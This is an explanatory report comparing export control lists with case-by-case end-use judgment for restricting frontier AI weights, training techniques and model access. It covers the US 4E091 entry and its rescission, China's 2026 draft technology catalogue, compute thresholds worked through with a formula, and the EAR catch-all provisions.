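# Control lists or end-use judgment for restricting frontier AI know-how

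## What is frontier AI know-how, and how can trade law restrict it?

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or information abroad. Governments once applied them mainly to weapons, but now also apply them to dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or weapons uses. A government can restrict such items in two ways. It can specify in advance which items need an export licence by publishing a control list that describes them by technical parameters. Or it can judge each transfer by its likely use and recipient, whether or not the item is on a list. Under the second approach, a pump that a dairy could buy without a licence may need one if the buyer is making nerve agents.

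Frontier AI know-how is whatever people need in order to build, run or exploit the most capable AI models. Attempts to restrict it through trade law are recent. The United States put the weights of some models on its control list in January 2025, never enforced the entry, and rescinded it in November 2026. In June 2026 it issued an order restricting two models made by the company Anthropic. China issued a draft list in October 2026. Whether a list or a case-by-case judgment works better depends a good deal on how the know-how spreads, which it does in at least three ways.

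### Weights, techniques and access

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, make up a working model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further without the developer's help or knowledge. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a theft or an employee's careless leak may go unnoticed, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that licensing authorities can see such intangible transfers far less readily than physical shipments. To prove a violation, they have to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics.

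Training techniques are the methods, data recipes and engineering knowledge that go into building a model. Some of this is recorded in documents and code, which can be transferred much as weights can. The rest is in people's heads, including which experiments failed and what to do when a long training run becomes unstable. That knowledge spreads when an engineer changes jobs or answers a question in casual conversation. Training techniques are also useful in part, unlike a weights file, half of which is close to worthless. Learning half of a rival's techniques might save months of work.

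Access means sending queries to a model and receiving answers while the weights stay on the owner's servers. It is the easiest to revoke of everything discussed here, because the owner can log queries, refuse some of them and close an account. But a user who collects enough answers can use them to train another model, which is called distillation, and a user who only wants the answers themselves, such as working attack code, doesn't need the weights. Some arrangements fall between access and possession of the weights, as when an outside researcher may fine-tune a hosted model or inspect its internal activity but can't download it.

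### The vocabulary of export law

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Department of Commerce to control dual-use exports, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The some forty states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items, and each state writes those lists into its own law. In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 gives members a shared dual-use list and shared rules on unlisted items, while national authorities handle most licensing. China's technology export catalogue separates technologies that nobody may export from those that need a licence.

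The American rules are the most useful source of definitions because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has spelled them out at length. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner, which includes uploads. A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. If a Californian developer sends a weights file to its Irish subsidiary, it exports the file. If the subsidiary then sends the file to Singapore, it re-exports it, and if it gives the file to another firm in Dublin, it makes an in-country transfer. American law also treats some disclosures to foreign nationals inside the United States as exports, known as deemed exports.

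A licence is government permission for a transfer that the regulations would otherwise forbid. A licence exception lets an exporter make such a transfer without applying for a licence, provided the transfer meets set conditions.

Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised the export rules to deal with technology and software that people store and send electronically, including through cloud computing. Sending or storing an unclassified file abroad no longer counts as an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in one of a group of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Russia. But someone who passes on a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the contents without a required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as for the contents themselves.

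The law also sorts items into software, technology and commodities. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item, and it may take any form, including conversation. A commodity is any article, material or supply except software and technology.

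Weights fit this scheme awkwardly. They are numbers that a program reads rather than a program, and they are closer to a finished product than to instructions for making one. Brockmann thinks a model may fall under either software or technology. He notes that the Wassenaar definition of technical data, which mentions "models" and "formulae", could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained models. The 2025 US entry for weights, 4E091, classifies them as technology, which is what the "E" stands for. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, so the category can decide whether showing something to a foreign colleague in San Francisco requires a licence.

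Training techniques look much more like technology in the ordinary legal sense. But under the Wassenaar approach, as SIPRI describes it, a control on technology is tied to a particular listed item and applies only to information "required" for that item to reach its controlled level of performance. Brockmann thinks most basic machine-learning algorithms would fail that test even where the finished model is a controlled item, because they serve so many other purposes. Access to a model fits the legal sense of technology worst of all, because the user receives a service and some text but no copy of the model.

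### What triggers a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* reduces an exporter's obligations to a few plain questions about the transaction. Four of them matter most here:

1. What is the item? The answer is its place on the Commerce Control List, the American control list, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number.
2. Where is it going?
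3. Who will receive it?
4. What will they do with it?

BIS adds a fifth, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons proliferation project.

The list-based route uses the first two questions together. An exporter classifies the item, finds the reasons for control in its list entry, and looks up the destination on a chart of countries. A mark in the relevant cell means the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies. The same item can therefore need a licence for one country but not for another.

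The questions about user and use apply to every item "subject to the EAR", whether or not it is on the list. That covers everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it now is, and some foreign products made with American technology. Most of these items usually need no licence, but an unlisted American model can suddenly need one because of who wants it. Lawyers call this kind of control a catch-all. It is also harder to avoid, because licence exceptions generally do not override restrictions based on user or use.

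### What the law leaves out

Two exclusions remove a large amount of AI knowledge from the scope of the EAR. One covers published information and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Publication can take place on an open website, in a public library or at a conference that any interested person can attend. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a journal or to foreign co-authors, provided the author intends it to become public.

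An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, seems to qualify if its users may also share it freely. Even the questions about user and use then mostly no longer apply, although Americans are still subject to a separate ban on supporting weapons proliferation, whether or not the information is public.

The exclusion for published material is a policy choice, and BIS has made exceptions to it before. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm frame or receiver. These exceptions would give regulators a precedent for controlling certain open weights, but the controls could not recover copies already downloaded.

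The other exclusion is for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that the researchers intend to publish are not subject to the EAR. The test is whether the research is open, not how theoretical it is. Wassenaar's exemption for "basic scientific research" is narrower in this respect, since it covers only work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a specific practical goal. If a university group finds a way to train models more cheaply and plans to publish it, the work could pass the American test but fail the Wassenaar one until the paper is out.

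Under a note to the American rule, research results become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. This is the important part for frontier developers, because most of what makes a leading laboratory's models better than its competitors' is presumably kept that way. Deciding to publish the know-how takes it back out of the reach of export law, however dangerous it is.

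The research exclusion has two further limits that affect outside researchers. First, it covers only the results of research, so controlled technology that a company gives a university to study remains controlled. Second, it depends on the freedom to publish. A research sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information without affecting the exclusion, but the exclusion does not apply while the sponsor holds a general veto over the findings.

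### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about whether to tell people exactly what they may not do or to give them a general test. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as a problem in economics and distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the officials who judge them later.

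The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends on the number of transfers. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each transfer, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. Over *n* transfers, the rule is cheaper when *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). A control list, which is a rule, looks worthwhile for something that thousands of firms ship every week, but not for something that a handful of companies transfer a few times a year. The formula also assumes that lawmakers write the list only once. Because frontier models become ordinary within about a year, lawmakers have to keep revising the list, which adds *R* each time, and fewer transfers fall under each version.

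Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily work out in advance how it applies. Control lists meet this condition fairly well in the United States, where an exporter who is unsure of an item's classification has a right to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for it, and BIS accepts a duty to answer.

A list entry that covers every model above some amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) will catch harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. This happens because the rule is crude, and rules don't have to be. Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from the question of how detailed it is. Lawmakers can write a more detailed rule if they are willing to put in the effort, and an exporter or official who applies a standard in a hurry, with little information about the buyer,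 may draw a cruder line than a careful list would.

Control lists correspond only roughly to rules, and end-use judgment only roughly to standards. Listing an item usually requires exporters to apply for permission rather than banning its export. The list is a rule about who must apply, but officials decide each application on its facts, which is closer to applying a standard. List entries also contain phrases that are open to interpretation. Brockmann observes that states read "specially designed", a common test for software, as strictly or leniently as they see fit. Conversely, some controls on users work like rules because they are lists. The US Entity List, for example, names particular foreign organisations.

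The comparison is weakest on timing. Kaplow's standard is given content after the act, whereas an exporter who suspects a bad end use and applies for a licence gets a decision before the export. The judgment comes afterwards only when the exporter misses or ignores the warning signs. Judging after the act is tolerable in much of the law, because the prospect of a penalty deters most people and a court can order compensation when deterrence fails. But penalising an exporter of model weights doesn't remove the recipient's copy, which is usually in a country where the court has no power.

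## How would a control list describe an AI model?

Before applying for a licence to send a model abroad, a developer has to determine whether the model is on the control list, a step lawyers call classification. In the United States, this starts with the military lists, because the State Department's arms rules cover both a missile and a model built to steer it. If no military entry fits, the developer checks the Commerce Control List. An item that fits no entry there is classified as EAR99, a residual class, and needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or if its user or use triggers a licence requirement.

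Each entry's code shows what sort of item it covers. The first digit gives the industrial category, and the letter gives the product group: A for equipment, B for test and production gear, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The 2025 entry for model weights, 4E091, is therefore classed as technology in the computer category.

### Numbers, and the tests that replace them

A control list can usually describe hardware by a figure from its datasheet. The American entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, uses a score called total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The entry covers chips that score 4,800 or more, among others. The manufacturer knows a chip's score before shipping the first one.

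A control list could describe a model using several figures, which differ in who can check them. Anyone who holds the model file can count its parameters. The file doesn't record the compute used in training, so an inspector has to rely on the developer's logs or on an estimate. A test score depends on who runs the test and how much effort they put into prompting, and a model's rank depends on what other developers have released at the time.

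Most entries for software and technology set no numerical threshold of their own. They cover software "specially designed" for a listed piece of equipment, or technology "required" for it. When no entry was written with AI in mind, coverage usually depends on these two phrases.

The American definition of "specially designed" works in two steps, which lawyers call catch and release. The first step catches software if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance described in a control list entry, or if it is for use with a listed item. The second releases it if, for example, the developer made it for general purposes with no particular item in mind, or for both listed and unlisted items. The developer has to support such a claim with documents from the time of development, so a company can't invent a general purpose for its product after receiving an order.

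If a company builds a model to identify aircraft from the signals of one listed radar, the definition catches the model, and the general-purpose release does not apply. If the radar's maker instead uses an ordinary classifier that a different firm sells to farmers, factories and hospitals, the first step catches the classifier because it now works with a listed item, but the second step releases it because it was developed for general use.

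"Required" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains it in its definitions with a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. With methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz. With D and E as well, the manufacturer can reach 400. Only D and E count as "required", even though nobody could make the faster version without A, B and C.

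The same reasoning applies to AI. A list entry might cover systems that recognise vehicles from the air with more than 95% accuracy. A developer could reach 80% with a standard network, a standard training procedure and some public photographs. Adding a set of carefully labelled aerial images and a method for seeing through camouflage would take the system past 95%. The images and the camouflage method are therefore required technology, but the training procedure isn't, even though the system depends on it completely.

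The test gives odd results when the controlled figure is training compute. It covers know-how for keeping tens of thousands of chips working on one training run for months, since this is peculiarly responsible for exceeding, say, 10^26 operations. It doesn't cover a method that produces an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, because that method moves the developer further below the threshold. Yet a foreign rival with few chips would much rather have the efficient method.

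Kolja Brockmann, in an analysis for SIPRI, expects basic machine-learning algorithms to fail the "required" test in most cases but is more open to purpose-built data and models passing it. Brockmann suggests looking for indications of this at each stage of development, from the developers' goals, through the data they gather and the learning method they choose, to the training itself. Raw data enables little, but as developers label, trim and add to it, the data set tends to reflect more of what they want the model to do. Far fewer projects could use a million aerial photographs with every air-defence battery outlined than could use a million photographs from the web.

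Brockmann notes that many arms producers collect and label their own training data or commission a proprietary set. An official who finds such a data set has fairly good evidence of what the resulting model is for. The evidence is much weaker for an off-the-shelf product designed for many applications, though a buyer may still put it into a sensitive military system. Brockmann thinks controls can't cover every transfer of widely applicable data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

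Both tests therefore sort models by what their developers designed them for, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. A frontier language model can probably help with far more kinds of sensitive work than a narrow image recogniser can. But because its developers built it for general use, it would most likely remain uncontrolled under both tests. A government that wants such a model on its list has to describe it directly, in an entry with its own parameters.

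### How an entry gets onto a list

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members share control lists, takes decisions by consensus, so any participant, including Russia, can block a new entry. China is not a participant and would not be bound by one. SIPRI's proposal is correspondingly modest. It would add entries to the Wassenaar and European Union lists for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that also help exporters classify the associated data and models. That would settle some of the hard cases about narrow systems but would not change how general-purpose models are treated.

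American law has a separate route for technologies that the international regimes haven't listed. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sets up a standing process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. They must also notify the public and take comments.

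The Commerce Department then sets the controls, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must propose that the relevant international regime control the technology too. If the regime has not done so after three years, Commerce may decide whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral controls. The drafters evidently saw such controls as temporary, because a foreign buyer who can't get something from America may get it from another country.

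In November 2018, BIS asked for public comment on fourteen broad categories of technology, including AI and machine learning. The AI control that followed in January 2020 was far narrower and used a temporary category called 0Y521, where Y stands for any product-group letter. BIS can place an item there if no existing entry covers it and it gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy calls for control. A listing lasts a year unless BIS renews it, giving BIS time to work out a permanent entry.

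The 2020 listing covered software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. To fall under it, a program had to meet every part of a long description:

- It had a graphical interface in which the user marked objects, to collect examples of the thing to look for and examples of other things.
- It evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples.
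- It trained a deep convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, on the results.
- It then found objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern to that of the examples.

An exporter needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The entry did not cover a program that ran from a command line or one that handled rotation differently. This is about as precise as a list entry for AI can get. An engineer could classify most programs in an afternoon, but a competitor could have avoided the entry with a modest redesign, and few products probably met the whole description.

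### The American entry for model weights

The entry for model weights went to the other extreme, with a very short description and a very broad claim of jurisdiction. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) created it in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule mostly about chips. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its official publication, and BIS took comments afterwards.

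Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models that took 10^26 or more operations to train. A closed model is one whose weights the developer hasn't published. The entry excluded open-weight models of any size. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since requiring permission to export them would achieve little when foreign customers could download something better.

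Because of that last exemption, the range of closed models on the American list could shrink each time anybody in the world published a stronger model, without BIS changing a word. Chinese companies publish some of the largest open models. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, which People's Daily Online's report on the growing size of Chinese open models (2026) called the largest open-source model in the world. Size is a poor measure of strength, but a strong enough release by such a company could have taken an American competitor's model off the list. An exporter knew how much compute it had used and whether it had published a model's weights, but it also had to keep track of its rivals' releases to know whether the exemption applied.

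The licence requirement applied worldwide, so sending covered weights even to London or Tokyo required a licence or an exception. The main exception allowed transfers to companies with headquarters in the United States or eighteen partner countries, subject to conditions. The rule also applied to weights that a company produced abroad using advanced chips subject to American controls. Presumably BIS made the rule this broad because a recipient can easily send weights on to a third country.

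A foreign company could also rent cloud machines in Virginia, train a covered model on them and download its weights, and the cloud provider might never learn what the customer had made. Under the rule's guidance on warning signs, an American provider was to presume that the weights would leave the country if a customer with foreign headquarters trained a covered model on its machines. This gave providers a reason to find out what their largest customers were training.

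Entry 4E091 covered only model weights. It would not have restricted a developer from explaining its training methods to a foreign company, though other controls might have.

### Twenty-two months on the books

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

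In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. Commerce had sent nothing to Congress or the Accountability Office, but the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses and to the head of the Office before it can take effect. Congress can then vote to overturn the rule.

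According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the Accountability Office's opinion of 12 May 2026 accepted that Commerce did not have to submit the planned rescission, because it wasn't yet a final action. Commerce did have to submit the instruction not to enforce, because it applied to every regulated company from then on. The instruction also didn't count as internal agency procedure, because it effectively suspended duties to obtain licences and file reports, and Commerce had advertised a "significant positive impact" on the market and on third parties.

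A year after the government announced that it would not enforce 4E091, Pillsbury read the entry as still being the law. The firm advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, and a later administration might take a different view of the press release. A firm that hosted or serviced the weights could in principle have become liable too, because the export regulations forbid anyone to deal in an item they know was exported unlawfully.

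In Kaplow's account, one of the main attractions of a rule is that people can easily work out in advance what it requires. For these eighteen months, exporters had a duty to get a licence according to the regulations but not according to the press release. The wording of the entry did not cause this conflict. A list gives certainty only if the agency responsible for it either enforces it or repeals it.

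The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, rescinds the worldwide licence requirement and the other changes from January 2025. It describes this as formalising the decision announced in May 2025. The rest of the rule covers chips and computing power, and includes a new end-use control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Model weights again have no entry of their own, and the repealed entry, 4E091, has no enforcement record from which to judge how it would have worked.

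### China's draft catalogue

China's technology export catalogue prohibits some exports and restricts others. Exporters of a restricted technology ordinarily apply twice, first for a letter of intent before they negotiate seriously with the foreign party, and then for a licence after signing a contract.

AI has been in the catalogue since August 2020, when the authorities restricted exports of technologies for speech synthesis, AI voice interfaces and using people's data to recommend content to them. The timing suggested a concern with TikTok, whose Chinese owner was then under American pressure to sell it. The entries describe what the technologies do, but set no performance threshold below which a recommendation algorithm could be exported freely.

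The authorities have revised the catalogue several times since. Zhong (2025), in *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published*, reported that they added methods for making battery cathodes in July 2025. A much larger proposal followed on 16 October 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. Of its 40 proposed additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI items fall under large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing.

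The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to the news agency Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation (Xie and Huang, 2026). They would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. Exporters may find this distinction hard to apply because a general-purpose model can often both find a flaw and write the code to exploit it.

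Some of the proposed bans depend on the data a model was trained on or what it is used for. The Global Times report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes bans on the core technology of large models trained with key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. An official can't apply these entries from a specification sheet, but has to judge how sensitive the data was or how critical the system is. Applying the list therefore still requires some case-by-case judgment.

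The draft uses numerical thresholds for large models in general. A model can qualify by meeting any one of several tests, including 10^26 FLOP of training compute and 2 trillion parameters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a third criterion may be how a model ranks against others. If so, a model could go on or off the list because of what competitors did, much as under the American exemption for weaker closed models.

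The draft also covers the know-how for training covered models, which 4E091 left out. This fits the form of the Chinese law, whose catalogue is a list of technologies. Whether anyone can enforce such an entry against engineers' unwritten knowledge is a separate question.

In the ministry's questions and answers, which the news site ifeng (2026) carried in full, a spokesperson calls the scope precise and limited. Most of the proposed technologies come with specific technical indicators, and the controls don't cover products made with these technologies. The ministry also promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but it doesn't commit to a timetable, so exporters can rely on the promise less than they could have relied on the automatic adjustment in the American entry.

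Xie and Huang report that the spokesperson's general test for an export is whether restricted technology leaves China. A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's servers in Jakarta exports the technology and needs a licence. If it runs the model on its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk more manageable, it may get an automatic licence. The ministry says that serving foreign customers through a programming interface, an app, a website or a subscription service does not export the model's technology.

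The same exclusion covers lightweight versions that run locally on a user's device. This is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's general test, because a set of weights does leave the country, even if it is a smaller set. The ministry seems to think that a model small enough to run on a phone reveals too little to matter. That may be right for most products, but it depends on how much of the large model's ability the small one keeps.

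Open models get two kinds of favourable treatment. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Publishing a restricted technology would still count as exporting it, but the developer could get an automatic licence, under a procedure meant to let the export go ahead almost as soon as the company files. The United States reached a similar result by leaving published weights out of the entry. The Chinese method gives officials advance notice of each release and a chance to object.

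The list is a draft, and the ministries took comments on it until 15 November 2026, so the figures may change in the final catalogue. A duty to register exports is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology named in the draft has had to register beforehand on the ministry's online platform, even if the export was already under way, and the duty continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a Chinese owner:

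- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by assigning a patent;
- licenses it for use abroad;
- comes under foreign control, or loses control of the technology to a foreign party;
- receives a notice from the ministry that some other transaction also needs registration.

The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. The announcement mentions registration but not approval. The ministry said in its answers on ifeng that the aim is to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks. BIS set its thresholds for weights before collecting comments. China's ministries will have records of some weeks or months of actual transactions when they set theirs, if companies register honestly.

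### Compute and parameters in a worked example

The two published figures in the Chinese draft can give opposite answers for the same model. A standard estimate of training compute is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the error.

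In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. Training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters takes 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so the total reaches the 10^26 threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens. Extending the training run from 16 trillion tokens to 17 trillion would move the model from just under the threshold to just over it.

Many recent models are sparse. Their parameters are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A sparse model might have 2 trillion total parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 3% of the threshold, and the developer would need to train on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach it.

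Whether the sparse model still falls under the parameter test depends on which parameters count. The table shows the result under both readings and includes a large dense model that had a fairly short training run.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute | 10^26 FLOP | 2 trillion, counting total | 2 trillion, counting active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
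| Sparse | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No |
| Dense, short run | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 5 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |

The parameter test more likely refers to total parameters than to active ones. Developers normally quote the total when they give a model's size. A test of 2 trillion active parameters would also add little to the compute test, since a model that large passes 10^26 after training on only about 8 trillion tokens. A test of total parameters would cover sparse models that the compute test misses. But a company with a sparse model would want the final catalogue to state explicitly which count applies.

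Moonshot's models show how much depends on whether total or active parameters count. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, so K2 is below both the parameter figure and the compute threshold on either reading. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the parameter figure if the total counts. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters as K2, which is a guess, about 90 billion are active, and Moonshot would have had to train it on about 185 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. K3 is already public and so outside the draft controls, but an unpublished successor of the same design could need a licence under the Chinese draft and would have been far below the threshold in the American entry.

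The formula also covers only one ordinary training run. Developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and for generating artificial training data with other models. An entry needs to specify whether this additional compute counts. It would hardly matter for the sparse model in the table, which would remain well below 10^26 even with ten times the compute. But a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is already at 9 × 10^25, and another 12% for reinforcement learning would bring the total above 10^26.

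## How can an export be restricted when the item is on no list?

Now that the United States has rescinded entry 4E091, most American model weights need an export licence only if a catch-all control applies. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, writing for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, trace these controls to the early 1990s, when officials wanted to control widely available goods that were useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

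### The uses that need a licence

Sections 744.2 to 744.4 of the EAR contain the core of the system, and each names a kind of weapons work.

eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers nuclear explosives and facilities outside international safeguards. It also covers some civil work, such as reprocessing fuel and separating isotopes, even at sites that inspectors visit. A company that adapts a model to help run a safeguarded enrichment plant may therefore need a licence although nobody there wants a bomb. The section exempts a group of mostly allied countries.

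The missile provision, eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, covers rockets (including space launchers) and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, if the work takes place in or for a country in Country Group D:4. This American list of countries of missile concern includes China and Pakistan. The provision also covers any rocket or drone meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever its range or location, except those in the nuclear forces of the United States, Britain and France. Section 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons worldwide.

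These three sections therefore cover an unlisted item only if its use is listed, and they don't list ransomware, mass surveillance or a general lead in AI. An exporter who knows that a gang will use a model to break into banks may be committing a crime, but the weapons catch-alls don't require it to apply for a licence.

### What the exporter has to know

The three sections apply only if the exporter "knows" about the prohibited use. Under the American definition, which BIS quoted in a 2004 proposal to change it, people know something if they are sure of it or aware of a high probability of it. An official or a court can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, the export rules have used this test since 1996, and American anti-bribery law has used it since 1988, largely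 against companies that pay bribes through agents. An exporter that sells through a distributor and asks no questions is in much the same position as those companies.

The 2004 proposal would have added a "reasonable person" standard, which the definition still lacks. An exporter who carelessly missed the signs is therefore in a better position than one who noticed them and chose to ignore them, though it may be hard to prove which happened.

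The "high probability" standard also leaves out a good deal of risk. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its customer works on biological weapons, it probably does not have "knowledge" and may not need a licence, although a government would hardly accept that risk.

BIS publishes "Know Your Customer" guidance on how to act under this test. Exporters should look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an inappropriate use, user or destination. Typical examples are a buyer who won't discuss what the product is for, or a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business. An exporter can usually take the customer's word unless there is a red flag, which has to be satisfactorily explained before the export goes ahead. An exporter who is still worried after asking should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application.

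This guidance assumes that sellers learn something about their buyers. A machine tool manufacturer, for example, hears about the buyer's factory floor, power supply and operator training. But someone buying a copy of a model's weights needs to tell the seller very little.

### When the government knows more than the exporter

Officials may have intelligence about a buyer that no exporter could find. Each of the weapons provisions therefore lets BIS inform a person that a particular export, or any export of certain items to a certain user, needs a licence. Lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. BIS used this power in the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

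BIS's test is whether there is an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, the prohibited activity. It doesn't have to show that misuse is highly probable, so it can act on the one-in-ten case above. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give specific notice or direct somebody else to give it. If notice is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days. There is no comment period.

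An individual letter binds the company that receives it, so a competitor may remain free to sell something similar to the same customer until BIS writes to it too. BIS can also notify all exporters at once by amending the regulations. An exporter that has received no letter must still apply for a licence if it knows of a prohibited use.

### Soldiers and military intelligence

Separate provisions cover military buyers. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence for any item, listed or not, going to a military user in Russia or Belarus. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the general requirement covers only items in a supplement to the regulations. A model in the residual class EAR99 would ordinarily fall outside that supplement, so a company could probably send one to an ordinary Chinese army unit without a licence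 under this section, unless BIS had told it that one was needed.

Military intelligence is different. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it is intended, even in part, for a military-intelligence use or user in one of the following countries:

- Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela;
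- a country in the groups E:1 and E:2, such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea.

Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, but the definitions of military-intelligence user and use are narrow. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence use is work on military equipment that supports such an organisation. Civilian spy agencies come under section 744.21, which applies more narrowly to China.

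In the named countries, the section lists organisations only as examples, so an exporter has to work out whether an unlisted buyer qualifies. Elsewhere the list is complete, so a Chinese military-intelligence office in a third country qualifies only if the section names it. An exporter still needs a licence, however, if it knows that the item will go on to China for a prohibited use.

### What Americans may not support

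All the controls so far depend on an item that is subject to American law. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* applies to people instead. A "US person" may not, without a licence, support:

- nuclear explosives, outside a group of mostly allied countries;
- missiles in Country Group D:4 or E:2;
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere;
- plants for making chemical-weapons precursors, outside a group of partner countries;
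- military-intelligence uses and users in the countries that section 744.22 covers.

Support includes shipping a foreign item from one foreign country to another, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the prohibited activity. "May" is a weaker condition than the "will be used" standard in the item controls. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, including a visiting student.

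The restriction applies even if the underlying model is public or foreign. The section excludes published information and fundamental research from special controls on chipmaking in China, but it states that this exclusion doesn't limit the main prohibitions. An American engineer who sets up a Chinese open-weight model for a bioweapons programme therefore needs a licence, which BIS would deny.

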